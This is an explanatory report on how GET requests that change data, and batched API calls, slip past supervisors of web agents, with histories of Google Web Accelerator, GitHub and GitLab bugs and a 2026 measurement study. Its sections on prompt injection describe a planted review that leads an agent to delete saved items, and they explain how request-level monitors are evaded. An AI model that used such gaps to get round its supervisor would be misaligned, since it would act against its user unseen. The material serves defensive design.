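# State-changing GET requests and batched API calls as security risks for web agents

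## What a safe HTTP method promises and how one request can hold many operations

A web agent is a program that uses a language model to browse sites or call web APIs for a user, often inside the user's own logged-in session. It acts by sending requests to servers over HTTP, the protocol that carries traffic between browsers and web servers. Agents, and the programs that supervise them, often assume that a GET request only reads data and that one request performs one action. These assumptions are usually right, but they fail when a server changes data in response to a GET or when a single request carries several operations. In those cases, the log may show only what looks like harmless browsing.

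Suppose a user of an invented shop, shop.example, asks an agent to report which saved items have become cheaper, without changing anything. The page shows a price and a small cross beside each item. The cross is an ordinary link, and the agent follows it, perhaps because a link beside an item usually leads to more about the item. Following the link sends a GET request. The supervising program lets GET requests through and holds all others for the user's approval, so this one reaches the server, which removes the item and returns the shorter list.

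### The parts of a request

The request that removed the item looked like this:

```
GET /saved?remove=17 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=4f9c21
```

The first word is the method, the kind of request the client is making. The address within the site follows, made up of a path, `/saved`, and a query string, which is everything after the question mark. Together with the host name, they make up the URL, `https://shop.example/saved?remove=17`. The lines below are headers, which carry information about the request. A POST request usually also has a body, a block of data after the headers that might hold the fields of a form, but this request has none.

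The cookie header matters most for security. A cookie is a small piece of data that the server gives the browser, typically at login, and the browser sends back with later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2025) describes it as a way for servers to maintain a session over a protocol that otherwise keeps almost no record of earlier requests. The shop needs the cookie to tell whose list to shorten. A request sent with the cookie carries the user's authority, regardless of who or what chose the link.

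IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list of methods, records whether each method is safe and whether it is idempotent. The table lists the methods that matter most here. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defined the new QUERY method in June 2026.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | A copy of the resource at this URL | yes | yes |
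| HEAD | The same, but only the headers | yes | yes |
| OPTIONS | The ways of communicating with this resource | yes | yes |
| TRACE | A test echo of the request | yes | yes |
| QUERY | The answer to a query in the body | yes | yes |
| PUT | Replacement of the resource with the body | no | yes |
| DELETE | Removal of the resource | no | yes |
| PATCH | A partial change to the resource | no | no |
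| POST | Whatever processing this resource applies to the body | no | no |

A method is idempotent if sending the same request many times has the same intended effect as sending it once. This lets clients retry requests. If the connection drops before the response to a DELETE arrives, the client can send it again, because the resource will be gone either way. An idempotent request can still do harm, since a single DELETE can remove something a person wanted to keep. Safety and idempotence are easy to confuse. In a mailing-list debate about these definitions, Prescod (2002) called PUT safe but not idempotent, when it is actually idempotent but not safe.

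### What "safe" covers

The current definition comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the web's protocol standards as numbered documents called RFCs. Section 9.2.1 of RFC 9110, *HTTP Semantics* (2022), defines a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. This definition concerns what the client requests, and the server may still do things in response that are not read-only, or are even harmful. The client is not accountable for those actions because it did not request them.

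Some of these side effects are of little concern because the person who clicked loses nothing. Most servers log every request, and the IETF considers this safe even if the log fills the disk and crashes the server. Clicking an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account.

The IETF sets a stricter rule for URLs that contain an action, such as `page?do=delete` in editing software. If the purpose of such a URL is an unsafe action, the resource owner must disable that action for requests with a safe method. The shop's `saved?remove=17` breaks this rule. It is a state-changing GET, meaning a GET request that causes a write the client may not have expected. A write is any lasting change to data on a server, such as an order, a deletion or a new permission.

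Nothing in the protocol enforces this duty. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* notes that web server software such as Apache or Nginx cannot keep GET read-only by itself, so the application has to. The page opens with the short definition that many developers probably remember, that a safe method does not alter the state of the server. The IETF's definition settles who is to blame if a request does change something, but it does not guarantee that nothing will change. A supervisor that allows GET requests without checking them needs that guarantee.

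The HTTP standard encourages such supervisors. It distinguishes safe from unsafe methods partly so that crawlers and prefetching programs can run without the risk of causing harm. The distinction also lets client software restrict its automated use of unsafe methods when it handles untrusted content, as web agents routinely do. The IETF also recommends that client software distinguish safe from unsafe actions when it presents them to a user, so that the user knows about an unsafe action before it happens. Asking for approval before a POST follows this advice, but it doesn't protect against harmful requests that are sent without approval.

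### The 2002 argument over who decides

Standards writers knew about this gap early. In April 2002, the public mailing list of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which sets out design principles for the web, discussed when sites should use GET. Dan Connolly of the W3C had proposed the principle that safe methods must not be used for unsafe operations such as writing or buying. Masinter (2002), a co-author of the HTTP/1.1 specification, replied that the HTTP working group had discussed the matter at length and concluded that the server, not the method, ultimately determines whether an operation is safe.

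Masinter mentioned an earlier mechanism for marking safe requests. *The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) proposed a header with which a server could mark a request as safe to repeat, mainly for harmless POST requests. The mark arrives with the response, after the server has acted on the request. Masinter said this was enough for most of the use cases, which concerned whether a browser could resend a form. Prescod thought labels after the fact were almost always a waste of time, because a program that follows links has to know beforehand whether a request is safe. Prescod is clearly right in the case of an agent with access to a user's account, because the saved item is already gone by the time a response could carry a warning.

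Fielding (2002), who also co-wrote HTTP/1.1, explained that HTTP requires the meaning of a GET to be safe but not its results, a distinction that remains in today's standard. If a GET causes someone to lose property, including money, the implementation is at fault, not the user of the interface.

Allen (2002), writing from Microsoft, wanted to tell developers that systems should not rely on GET being safe, especially for URLs with query strings. Allen said that most crawlers and many caches already skipped such URLs. Nottingham (2002) disputed this and asked how caching and crawling could work at all if nobody could rely on GET. The HTTP/1.1 specification gave Allen some support. Connolly (2004) pointed to a passage in it that restricted the caching of URLs containing a question mark, because some applications had traditionally used them for operations with significant side effects.

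Nottingham's question has a reasonable answer for crawlers. They mostly visit sites without logging in, so their GET requests seldom reach anything they could delete, and many account pages can break the convention without a crawler ever encountering the problem. Software that runs inside a login does encounter it, as Google's Web Accelerator did in May 2005. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) described how the accelerator loaded links in password-protected applications ahead of time, including "delete" links. A web agent in a user's session has the same kind of access.

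The Technical Architecture Group had by then published its advice in *URIs, Addressability, and the use of HTTP GET and POST* (Jacobs, 2004). The document sets out the principle that agents (in the older sense of any client software) take on no obligations by following links, and gives designers a test for choosing between the two methods. A site should use POST if the request is more like an order than a question, if it changes something in a way the user would notice, or if the user will be held accountable for the result. Under this test, a visitor counter can go up with each GET, because being counted doesn't commit the visitor to anything.

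Jacobs also gives the example of a mailing list that asks new subscribers to confirm by email. If following the link in the message completes the subscription, a mail program that fetches links in advance subscribes its owner without consent. In the correct design, the link opens a page with a Confirm button that sends a POST. A W3C slide from the same period, *HTTP GET used for unsafe interactions (not good)*, applies the same reasoning to an "Add to Cart" link.

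Shop.example can apply the same fix by turning the cross into a button that sends a POST and making the server refuse `remove` in GET requests. Developers are likely to forget the server change. If they change only the page, the old URL still works for anyone who has it in a bookmark, an email or a model's context.

### Why browsers are more lenient with GET

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is an attack in which one site makes a user's browser send a request to another site with the user's login attached. Suppose a user who is logged in at shop.example opens a hostile page with a link or form that points at the shop. If the browser attaches the session cookie to the resulting request, the shop treats the request as coming from the user.

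Two common defences against cross-site request forgery depend on the distinction between safe and unsafe methods. One is a token, described in Django's *Cross Site Request Forgery protection*. Django, a web framework, sets a cookie with a random secret that other sites cannot read, and a form on the genuine site sends back a matching value. A forged POST fails because it lacks that value. GET requests need no token, so Django's documentation lists keeping GET free of side effects as the first defence. The other is a component in the standard library of the programming language Go (2025), which rejects cross-origin browser requests with unsafe methods but always allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. A comment in the component warns developers not to change state on those three methods.

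The other defence is a cookie attribute called SameSite. With `SameSite=Lax`, the browser withholds the cookie from a POST that another site starts, but sends it with the GET when the user follows a link from another site. Several browsers now restrict cross-site cookies by default. Blocking only third-party cookies would not be enough because, according to a W3C draft on cookie behaviour, the browser would still send cookies when another site submits a form by navigating the whole page to the target.

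This leniency keeps ordinary links working. People expect to click a link in an email and arrive logged in, which `SameSite=Strict` prevents by withholding the cookie there too. A token in every URL would spoil bookmarks and shared links. The leniency adds little risk when GET only reads, because the hostile site normally cannot see the page that comes back. But a GET that writes is left unprotected, so a link to `saved?remove=17` on any forum will remove the item for any logged-in user who clicks it.

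These defences do even less against a misled agent, because they check that a request came from the site's own page. An agent working in the user's browser is on that page, and when it presses a button there, the form supplies the token as it would for a person. Replacing the shop's link with a button therefore doesn't stop an agent from removing items. It only means the removal is sent as a POST, which a supervisor can recognise and hold for approval.

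The agent in the shop example made a mistake on its own, but an attacker can also cause one deliberately. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in content that an agent reads, such as a product review, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. If the text leads the agent to send a state-changing GET request, a supervisor that treats GET requests as safe will not stop it.

### One URL, one POST, any number of operations

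The outer form of a POST request tells an observer very little about whether the request changes anything on the server. Reschke and colleagues give the example of a news feed search that a client sends as a POST, with the search terms in the body. Without specific knowledge of that server, nobody can tell from the request that it only reads data. Using POST here makes sense because long queries do not fit well into URLs, and URLs tend to end up in logs. Masinter (2002) had already argued on the W3C list that a harmless operation involving a file upload should not have to put the file in the URL.

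GraphQL, a query language for web APIs, makes this the normal case. A GraphQL service usually has one URL for everything, and clients usually send it POST requests. The body says whether the client wants to read, with a query, or to change something, with a mutation. For the invented shop, these would be two such bodies:

```
query { savedItems { name price } }

mutation { removeSavedItem(id: 17) { name } }
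```

GraphQL queries and mutations both travel as a POST to the same address. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) names GraphQL among the systems that send complex reads by POST, and presents the QUERY method as a standard alternative, though adoption will probably take years. Until then, a filter that blocks POST also blocks many reads, which gives developers a reason to loosen it. Like a GET, a QUERY request will express only what the client asks for, and the server could still change data. The words `query` and `mutation` have the same limit, since a developer can break GraphQL's rules by writing a query that changes data.

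Remote procedure calls, or RPC, are an older and plainer design. The request names a function for the server to run and supplies the arguments. Many RPC services accept a list of calls in one request, an RPC batch:

```
[ {"call": "saved.list"},
  {"call": "saved.remove", "id": 17},
  {"call": "saved.remove", "id": 18} ]
```

This single POST to one URL holds one read and two writes. GraphQL can also combine several operations in one request. Its aliases are labels that let one document call the same field several times with different arguments. Some servers also allow array batching, which sends a list of separate documents in one request.

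### Two different errors

An operation is one unit of work that the server carries out, such as removing one item. A check that gives one verdict for each HTTP request is a request-level check. The simplest kind is a method filter, which looks at nothing but the method and might let only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS pass. An operation-level check applies to each operation after the server has parsed the request. For the shop, the difference comes out like this:

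| Request | What a request-level check records | What the server does |
|---|---|---|
| GET `/saved` | one read | one read |
| GET `/saved?remove=17` | one read | one write |
| POST with a single `saved.list` | one possible write | one read |
| POST with forty calls to `saved.remove` | one possible write | forty writes |

The check correctly counts the GET that removes item 17 as one operation but misclassifies it as a read. With the batch of forty removals, the error is in the count. The check correctly flags the request as a possible write and may also ask the user for approval, but the user approves one action and gets forty. Rate limits fail in the same way, since a limit of ten requests a minute permits 500 operations if each request contains fifty calls.

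The two errors need separate remedies. Moving removals from GET to POST corrects the first but doesn't shrink the batch. The second can be limited by capping the batch size, though that doesn't affect the link with the cross. The errors can also occur together, for instance if a classifier reads only the first call in a batch, finds `saved.list`, and allows the removals that follow as part of a read.

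A server can cover both by checking permissions for each operation. If the shop issues the agent a read-only login and checks that permission inside the function that removes an item, the removal fails whether it is requested through a link, a button or the thirtieth call in a batch. Jacobs had already remarked in 2004 that safety should be a property of operations themselves. Many sites offer no such login, however, and the person running the agent cannot add one. A supervisor between agent and server can parse the body and count the calls, but it also needs information about what each call does on that particular server. A function's name is only a hint, since one called `saved.list` might also clear the "price dropped" marks that the user wanted the agent to report.

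## Google Web Accelerator, 2005: a prefetcher that followed delete links

On May 4, 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a Windows program for making web pages load faster. It did this partly by prefetching, which means fetching the pages behind links before the user clicks them. A day later, the software company 37signals worked out that the program was deleting some of its customers' pages by following delete links.

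The pages belonged to Backpack, a web application for personal information that 37signals had launched that same week. 37signals explained on its blog that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on a page, including links such as "delete this" (Signal v. Noise, *Google Web Accelerator*, 2005). Backpack deleted items in response to GET requests, so fetching a delete link was enough to delete the item. Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that a few customers had also complained of deleted accounts on Backpack and the company's older application, Basecamp. 37signals blocked the accelerator within half an hour of finding the cause.

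A commenter on the 37signals post said the accelerator had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Mike Rumble, a web programmer in Britain, told Hicks that Apple's .Mac webmail had become unusable because every click led back to the sign-in page. Rumble suspected the accelerator was fetching the sign-out link as soon as he signed in.

### Why the requests carried the user's login

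Unlike a search engine's crawler, the accelerator ran on the user's own computer. Tao of Mac's *Google/Web Accelerator* describes it as a local proxy, a program that relays requests between the browser and the web. It therefore handled the pages the user saw after logging in, along with their cookies. Google (2005) confirmed in its privacy notice that the program retrieved pages before users requested them and temporarily cached other sites' cookies. Rumble's trouble also suggests that prefetched requests carried the session cookie, since a sign-out request without it would not normally have ended a session.

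Google did build in some limits. The accelerator left encrypted HTTPS pages alone, which kept it away from online banking, but many applications with logins still used plain HTTP in 2005. Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that it also ignored links containing a question mark, on the assumption that a link for something like a deletion would typically have one. Consider two ways in which shop.example, the invented shop, could write the address that removes a saved item:

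```
/saved?remove=17
/saved/remove/17
```

Under Google's rule, the program would skip the top address but could prefetch the bottom one, although both do the same thing. 37signals built its applications with Ruby on Rails, a framework that usually put the action in the path, which is probably why the program followed Backpack's delete links. Mayer conceded that the assumption might be wrong, and said that if it was, Google would have to redesign how the program chose links.

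Users who tested the program disagreed about which links it fetched. One commenter on the 37signals post could get it to prefetch only links that a page had explicitly marked for prefetching. Another saw ordinary links load after the pointer had rested on them for about half a second. David Heinemeier Hansson, the 37signals programmer who created Rails, said it followed every ordinary link outside HTTPS. If prefetching depended on where the pointer rested, that could explain why some people opened pages full of delete links and lost nothing.

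### The dispute over who was at fault

Many developers blamed the applications. Gregorio (2005), in *I'm sorry, I can't kiss it and make it better*, told 37signals that "Google didn't break your application, your application was broken". The programmer Tom Moertel argued that caching across the web depended on GET requests being safe, and that automated programs relied on the same convention to determine which links they could follow. He said that weakening it to protect badly built applications would hold back new kinds of software. On a mailing list about web standards, Sivonen (2005) called delete links objectively wrong under the HTTP specification and said that Google could follow them without being responsible for the results.

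Developers had also had plenty of warning from earlier incidents with crawlers. ImperialViolet (2005), the blog of a Google employee outside the accelerator team, describes an early wiki-like site with a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of every page. Google's crawler followed the links and wiped the site, which Google then seems to have recovered from its crawl data. Developers learned to keep such links off public pages, but many moved them behind a login, where they were just as unsafe.

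The other side thought it was reasonable to put delete links behind a login. Heinemeier Hansson pointed out that, under the specification of the time, GET "SHOULD NOT" take an action other than retrieval. In standards language, that wording allows exceptions for good reasons. Many developers had assumed that a login page was reason enough because no crawler could get past it. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, Heinemeier Hansson compared the program to a faulty car and demanded its withdrawal. Bicking, in *Breaking the Web We Have*, argued that a program that breaks previously working sites is broken, regardless of the specification. He also blamed HTML, which offered no way to make an ordinary link send a POST.

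Willison first took this side but changed his mind the same evening. The accelerator had exposed an existing weakness, since the same links were already open to cross-site request forgery. After that, it was hard to argue that requiring a login was a sufficient safeguard. Blocking the accelerator would restore the application's old behaviour but leave it open to forged requests.

Gregorio was right that the applications needed fixing, but Google should also have seen the damage coming, as Bicking argued. A reply to Sivonen in WHATWG's *A thought* called state-changing links extremely common regardless of the specification. Google's question-mark rule suggests that it knew this too, since it would not have needed the rule if it had fully trusted GET to be safe. However, the rule relied on a wrong guess about what unsafe links look like.

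Firefox prefetched more cautiously. It mainly fetched links that a site had marked for the purpose, so the site's developers decided which ones were suitable. Nottingham (2005), in *Prefetching (again)*, recalled that researchers had studied prefetching heavily in the late 1990s and concluded that it was not worth the overhead for ordinary proxies. Nottingham thought it made more sense when the content's publisher was involved, which would also have addressed the problem with delete links.

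### Headers, dialogs and buttons

The quickest defence used a header that the accelerator attached to its prefetch requests. If it had prefetched a removal link at shop.example, the request would have looked roughly like this:

```
GET /saved/remove/17 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=4f9c21
X-moz: prefetch
```

37signals advised other developers to look for the last line and respond with a 403, the status code for a forbidden request. Bicking published a three-line rule for doing this on the Apache web server. The check is simple and doesn't block the user's own clicks, but it works only for programs that identify themselves.

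Google soon stopped offering downloads. MediaPost's *Google Puts Brakes on Accelerator* (2005) reported that the company gave the number of users as the reason and did not mention the deletions. When the program returned in October, a participant in a WordPress mailing-list thread warned that it no longer sent the header, so the 403 defence would fail (quoted in Bainbridge, 2005, *Google Web Accelerator*). Bainbridge replied that a WordPress link such as `index.php?action=delete&id=123` was safe anyway because it contained a question mark. Deaton (2005), also in *Google Web Accelerator*, quoted Google's help page to the same effect.

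In *Google at it again*, Bicking (2005) first wrote that the new version had made things worse, then conceded in the comments that skipping URLs with question marks was an improvement and might be enough. This was clearly not enough for applications that put the action in the URL path. A poster on WebmasterWorld (2008) was still quoting Google's advice to refuse requests with the prefetch header, but would not promise that this worked. Google discontinued the accelerator later that year.

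Many applications already had what looked like a safeguard, a JavaScript dialog asking the user to confirm a deletion. The top line below shows a link with such a dialog, and the bottom line shows a button that does the same job:

```
<a href="/saved/remove/17" onclick="return confirm('Remove?')">x</a>

<form method="post" action="/saved/remove/17"><button>Remove</button></form>
```

When a person clicks the link, the browser runs the script in `onclick` and shows the question. If the person cancels, the script returns false and the browser sends no request. A prefetcher requests the address in `href` without a click, so the script never runs. The server cannot distinguish a confirmed click from a prefetch because both arrive as a GET for the same address. One commenter on Heinemeier Hansson's post suggested that Google could at least skip any link with an `onclick` script, though this would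 not have helped with delete links that had no dialog.

The button works because prefetchers follow links and don't submit forms. Moertel wrote a helper function of about ten lines to replace the unsafe links in a Rails project with buttons. Some developers objected that their designers wanted compact links, and that styling a button to look like a link didn't work consistently across browsers. Gregorio and Sivonen thought making a button look like a link was a mistake anyway, since people expect links to be harmless.

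Another proposal kept the link and added a script that would turn each click into a POST. But if `href` still holds the removal address and the server still accepts GET, any program that ignores the script and follows the link will still delete the item. The software consultancy thoughtbot later questioned the Rails habit of writing deletions as links with a special method, and preferred buttons because they make the action clearer to users.

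Some side effects don't fit either form. Bicking's example was webmail, where opening a message should be a GET but also marks the message as read. If a prefetcher opens the message, the user may never notice that it was new. A button for every message would be absurd. Instead, a script could send a separate POST to mark the message as read after the page has been on screen for a moment. A prefetcher that runs no scripts would then leave the message unread.

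### Crawlers on badly protected sites

Some sites lost data to ordinary crawlers because their login checks didn't work. The Daily WTF, which collects stories of software failures, described a content management system that turned visitors away if a cookie called "isLoggedOn" had the value "false". Google's crawler sent no cookies, so it passed the check. It also ignored the JavaScript that should have redirected it. A user had accidentally copied an "edit" link onto a public page, and the crawler followed it to the "Delete Page" links, which it also followed. The site's owners had to restore a fairly old version from backups. The crawler couldn't have deleted the pages if the server had required a valid session before every deletion.

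*Mythweb...beware the googlebot* (QuimaxW, January 2009) includes a server log entry from a home television recorder with an unprotected web page. The entry shows Google's crawler requesting an address that contained `delete=yes`, and the owner reported that every recording was gone. The address had a question mark, so the accelerator would have skipped it under Google's stated rule, but the crawler evidently followed no such rule.

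### Mail scanners and one-click unsubscribe

The same error occurs in email without any login. Many newsletters carry a List-Unsubscribe header containing a URL that lets a mail program offer its own unsubscribe button. The URL typically includes a code that identifies the subscriber, so anyone who requests it can act on the subscription. According to an early IETF draft on the problem, anti-spam software often automatically fetches all the URLs in a message's headers. If a GET request is enough to unsubscribe, the scanner unsubscribes someone who may not have opened the message.

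Senders responded by making the unsubscribe address open a confirmation page. This protected subscribers from scanners, but as Certified Senders Alliance's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017) explains, it broke the unsubscribe button in the mail program. The program would fetch the address for the user and receive a confirmation page that nobody would see.

RFC 8058, published in January 2017 as Levine and Herkula (2017), in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers*, solved this by giving the two kinds of request different methods. The sender adds a second header:

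```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://shop.example/unsubscribe/8f2c61>
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

The second line signals that the mail program can unsubscribe the user by sending a POST to the address. A scanner that only fetches the address sends a GET, which the sender can answer with the confirmation page. The subscriber needs only one click, and scanners can check links without cancelling subscriptions, provided they don't send the POST themselves. Levine and Herkula wrote about addresses in headers, but separating GET from POST in the same way would also protect links in the message body from scanners that open them.

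### Add-to-cart links in 2026

Shops still put actions behind GET links, and crawlers still follow them. *The AI & bot traffic reality check* (2026), by the WordPress hosting company Kinsta, counted 7.67 million bot requests to add-to-cart addresses within 24 hours across the sites Kinsta hosts. Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, sent 3.75 million of them, OpenAI's GPTBot sent 0.98 million, and Google's crawler sent 0.71 million. Two crawlers that don't belong to AI companies sent the rest.

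Kinsta counted requests and did not report how many carts changed. It explains in a separate article on WooCommerce, a widely used WordPress shop plugin, that such a request makes the server check the visitor's session and update the cart. A crawler that keeps no cookies would probably fill a series of temporary carts that no customer sees. The more obvious problem is server load, because the shop cannot answer these requests from stored copies of pages. Kinsta also has a commercial interest in stopping bots. According to PPC Land's *AI bots hammered WordPress cart pages 3.75M times in a day* (2026), Kinsta had launched a bot protection feature nine days before publishing the report.

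Kinsta recommends adding the cart addresses to robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site crawlers are asked to avoid, and challenging AI crawlers at the firewall. These steps should reduce the load, but any program that gets through can still add items to the cart with a GET request. Requiring POST would prevent a program from changing the cart just by following a link.

There is little evidence about agents, as opposed to crawlers. Kinsta writes that traffic from tools built to take actions already appears in infrastructure data, but gives no figures. Its crawler counts do not measure how often an agent working for a logged-in customer adds something to the cart by mistake. Such a mistake would matter more than a crawler's, because the item would be in a real customer's cart.

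### How an agent differs from a prefetcher

The accelerator prefetched links regardless of what they meant. A web agent reads a link's label and the surrounding text, then picks a link that seems useful for its task. An agent looking for a phone number in Backpack would have had little reason to follow "delete this", so it would probably have done far less accidental damage. But an agent can still misread a cross icon with no label beside an item, as in the earlier shop example.

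Choosing links by meaning also exposes the agent to prompt injection. Suppose someone falsely writes in a product review at shop.example that the cross beside each saved item opens its price history. That sentence would not have affected the accelerator, but an agent comparing prices might rely on it, click the cross and remove the item.

The site would also find an agent harder to detect than the accelerator. 37signals had the same complaint from several customers and a header that identified the program responsible. An agent that works through the user's normal browser may send the same headers as the user, and a single wrong click would look like the user's own. HTTPS doesn't keep the agent out either, because the agent sees pages after the browser has decrypted them. The agent may also accept a confirmation dialog, and it can press the POST button that keeps prefetchers out.

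## GitHub, GitLab and 10,000 websites: writes that GET or HEAD can reach

Making a delete button send a POST helps a supervising program only if the server refuses the same deletion by any other method, and many servers don't. GitHub and GitLab each had a gap of this kind that let other sites act in a user's account. Researchers have also measured how many popular websites accept a GET in place of the expected POST.

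### GitHub's approval page

GitHub lets other applications access a user's account through OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password. The application sends the user to an approval page on GitHub, which names the application and shows an "Authorize" button. Pressing the button sends a POST request with a CSRF token, and GitHub then grants access.

In 2019 the approval page and the button shared one URL. A GET returned the page, and a POST granted the access. GitHub had built this with Ruby on Rails, the framework behind Backpack, and its code worked roughly like this, in a simplified version for shop.example:

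```
accept GET and POST for /approve

if the method is GET:
    show the approval page
otherwise:
    grant the access
```

This is safe only if every request is a GET or a POST, and Rails also accepts HEAD requests, which ask only for a page's headers. Few developers write separate code for HEAD, so Rails passes a HEAD request to the code that handles GET and then drops the body of the response. The method is still HEAD inside that code, so GitHub's test for GET failed and its code granted the access.

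GitHub required a CSRF token for POST requests but exempted HEAD as a safe method, so any website could make a visitor's browser send GitHub a HEAD request that approved an application of the attacker's choice. The visitor never saw the approval page, and the attacker could read and change private data in the visitor's account. The security researcher Teddy Katz found the bug and reported it on June 19, 2019. GitHub confirmed it within eight minutes and fixed its own site in a little over three hours. A week later, it released fixed versions of GitHub Enterprise, the edition that companies run themselves, and paid Katz $25,000, its highest reward up to then.

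A method filter that lets GET, HEAD and OPTIONS pass would also have let this request through. Here a seemingly harmless HEAD request, which asks only for a page's headers, caused a more serious write than a delete link would, because an approved application can keep using its access long after the request.

The safer way to write the branch is to name the method that causes the write and refuse anything unexpected:

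```
if the method is POST:
    check the token, then grant the access
otherwise, if it is GET or HEAD:
    show the approval page
otherwise:
    refuse with 405
```

A 405 status code means the URL does not allow the request's method. Giving the button its own POST-only URL would also work, and would probably be harder to break by accident when someone edits the page.

HEAD requests to GitHub's OAuth page also caused a smaller problem for Firefox, according to a Mozilla bug report. When a browser extension started a login to a web service, Firefox first sent a HEAD request to check whether the user needed to see a login window. GitHub treated this request as the user refusing access. The cause may have been the same, if the HEAD request reached the code for the "Authorize" button without any sign that the user had pressed it. GitHub replied that it did not officially support HEAD in this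 flow. The reporter proposed letting extensions skip the check or send it as a GET.

GitHub has published bug reports on two related cases. In the first, GitHub made the addresses for account recovery codes accept only POST requests, so that another site could no longer load the codes without a valid token. In the second, GitHub skipped the confirmation for an OAuth request with fewer permissions than the user had already approved, so another site could remove permissions the user had given an application. Reducing permissions is still a write and could stop an application from working, though the developers may have seen no need to confirm it.

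### GitLab's GraphQL address

GitLab's own pages sent GraphQL mutations as POST requests with a CSRF token in a header. *CSRF on /api/graphql allows executing mutations through GET requests* (az3z3l, 2021), submitted to GitLab's bug bounty programme on March 10, 2021, showed that the server also accepted mutations by GET, without requiring a token. The report demonstrated this with a web page that created a public snippet, a short piece of shared code, in the account of any logged-in GitLab user who opened the page.

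At the invented shop, a request of this kind would look as follows (without the encoding that a real URL needs for the brackets):

```
GET /graphql?query=mutation{removeSavedItem(id:17){name}} HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: session=4f9c21
```

Someone skimming a log could easily mistake this for a read, because the method is GET and the parameter that holds the mutation is named `query`.

GitLab released the fix on July 1, almost four months after the report. Maxim (2021), in *GitLab Security Release*, rated the severity high (7.1 out of 10) and listed 13.12.6 and 14.0.2 as the fixed versions. NVD's *CVE-2021-22224*, the bug's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that an attacker could "call mutations as the victim".

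The report proposed that the server also check tokens on GET requests. This would have stopped the forgery, but the server would still have run mutations sent by GET, which a method filter overlooks. GraphQL's developers set a stricter rule in their draft specification for GraphQL over HTTP (GraphQL, 2022), which forbids using GET for mutations and requires the server to answer such a request with 405 and stop. They cite the long-established meaning of safe methods in HTTP. They also concede that `query` is a misleading name for the parameter and that `document` would have been better.

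To apply this rule, the server has to parse the document, because one document can contain several operations. The client picks the one to run with a separate parameter, `operationName`. Suppose shop.example receives this document in a GET request:

```
query List { savedItems { name } }

mutation Remove { removeSavedItem(id: 17) { name } }
```

The server should return the list if `operationName` is `List` and refuse the request if it is `Remove`. A supervisor that checks only the first word would classify both requests as queries.

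Servers can avoid the problem by accepting only POST. GraphQL's guide *Serving over HTTP* makes GET optional and limits it to queries. Some frameworks enforce that limit themselves. According to Silverstripe's *Security & best practices*, its GraphQL module requires POST for mutations by default, although a developer can remove the component that enforces this.

GitLab has had to fix forgery bugs in its GraphQL interface several times since. The vulnerability database GCVE lists one from 2024 that let an attacker run arbitrary mutations and another from April 2026, though neither record mentions GET. On August 17, 2026, GitLab (2026) announced a fix for a bug, also rated 7.1, that again let mutations run through GET requests. GitLab attributed it to improper request validation in the code that handles multiplex queries, which are several GraphQL documents sent together. Perhaps GitLab already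 checked single documents, but batches bypassed that check. If so, a supervisor could have misjudged both the kind of request and the number of operations.

### How Golinelli and colleagues tested 10,000 sites

In *When POST Becomes GET*, Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026) made what they believe is the first large measurement of how common the problem is. They looked for POST requests that still got an equivalent response when rewritten as a GET to the same address, with the parameters moved from the body into the URL. They call this "method interchangeability".

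Their tool, MIDE, works on requests collected by an automated Chromium browser. For each site, the browser visited up to ten pages without logging in, filled in forms with harmless values, clicked some of the buttons and recorded the POST requests that resulted. Many pages also send POST requests of their own while loading, and it recorded those too. MIDE then rewrote each POST that it could convert. For a search form at shop.example, the original and its rewritten version would be:

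```
POST /search            (body: q=lamp&sort=price)

GET /search?q=lamp&sort=price
```

If both return the same page of lamps, the server has probably read the parameters from the URL. But it may also have ignored them. Some servers return the same start page, or the same short "ok", to any request for an address. MIDE therefore sends another GET with no parameters at all, here called a bare GET. Compare two possible servers:

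| Request | A server that reads the parameters | A server that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| POST `/search` with `q=lamp` | lamps | start page |
| GET `/search?q=lamp` | lamps | start page |
| GET `/search` | empty search form | start page |

Without the bare GET, both servers would pass the test. With it, only the server that reads the parameters counts as a strong match.

MIDE compares the structure of responses because real responses rarely match word for word, since they contain things like times and random codes. The status codes must be equal, and the structures must be at least 95% similar. For a web page, structure means the order of the HTML tags, without the text. For JSON data, MIDE compares the field names and also rejects a match if fields such as "success" have different values.

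With the text left out, "Your address has changed" and "Your address has not changed" could look the same, because they could sit in identical tags. The researchers inspected 30 strong matches and 30 non-matches by hand, and in all 60 cases they agreed with MIDE on whether the rewritten GET matched the POST. With only 30 cases in each group, the error rate in either group could still be as high as about 10%.

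### What they found

The researchers used the 10,000 most popular sites in Tranco, a public ranking, as of May 7, 2026. Their browser recorded POST requests on 3,200 of these sites. On 2,734 sites MIDE could rewrite and resend at least one, which gave 14,244 requests in all. They fell into four groups:

| Rewritten GET matches the POST | Bare GET matches the POST | Requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
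| yes | no | 1,228 (8.6%) | strong match |
| yes | yes | 1,782 (12.5%) | ambiguous |
| no | yes | 242 (1.7%) | no match |
| no | no | 10,992 (77.2%) | no match |

The strong matches came from 407 sites, or 4.1% of all those tested. But only 2,734 sites had a request that MIDE could resend, and 14.9% of those produced a strong match. The second figure is more useful for estimating how often a site that relies on POST also accepts a GET. Golinelli and colleagues also counted distinct addresses, so that repeated requests didn't count twice, and found that 646 of 8,291 (7.8%) were interchangeable.

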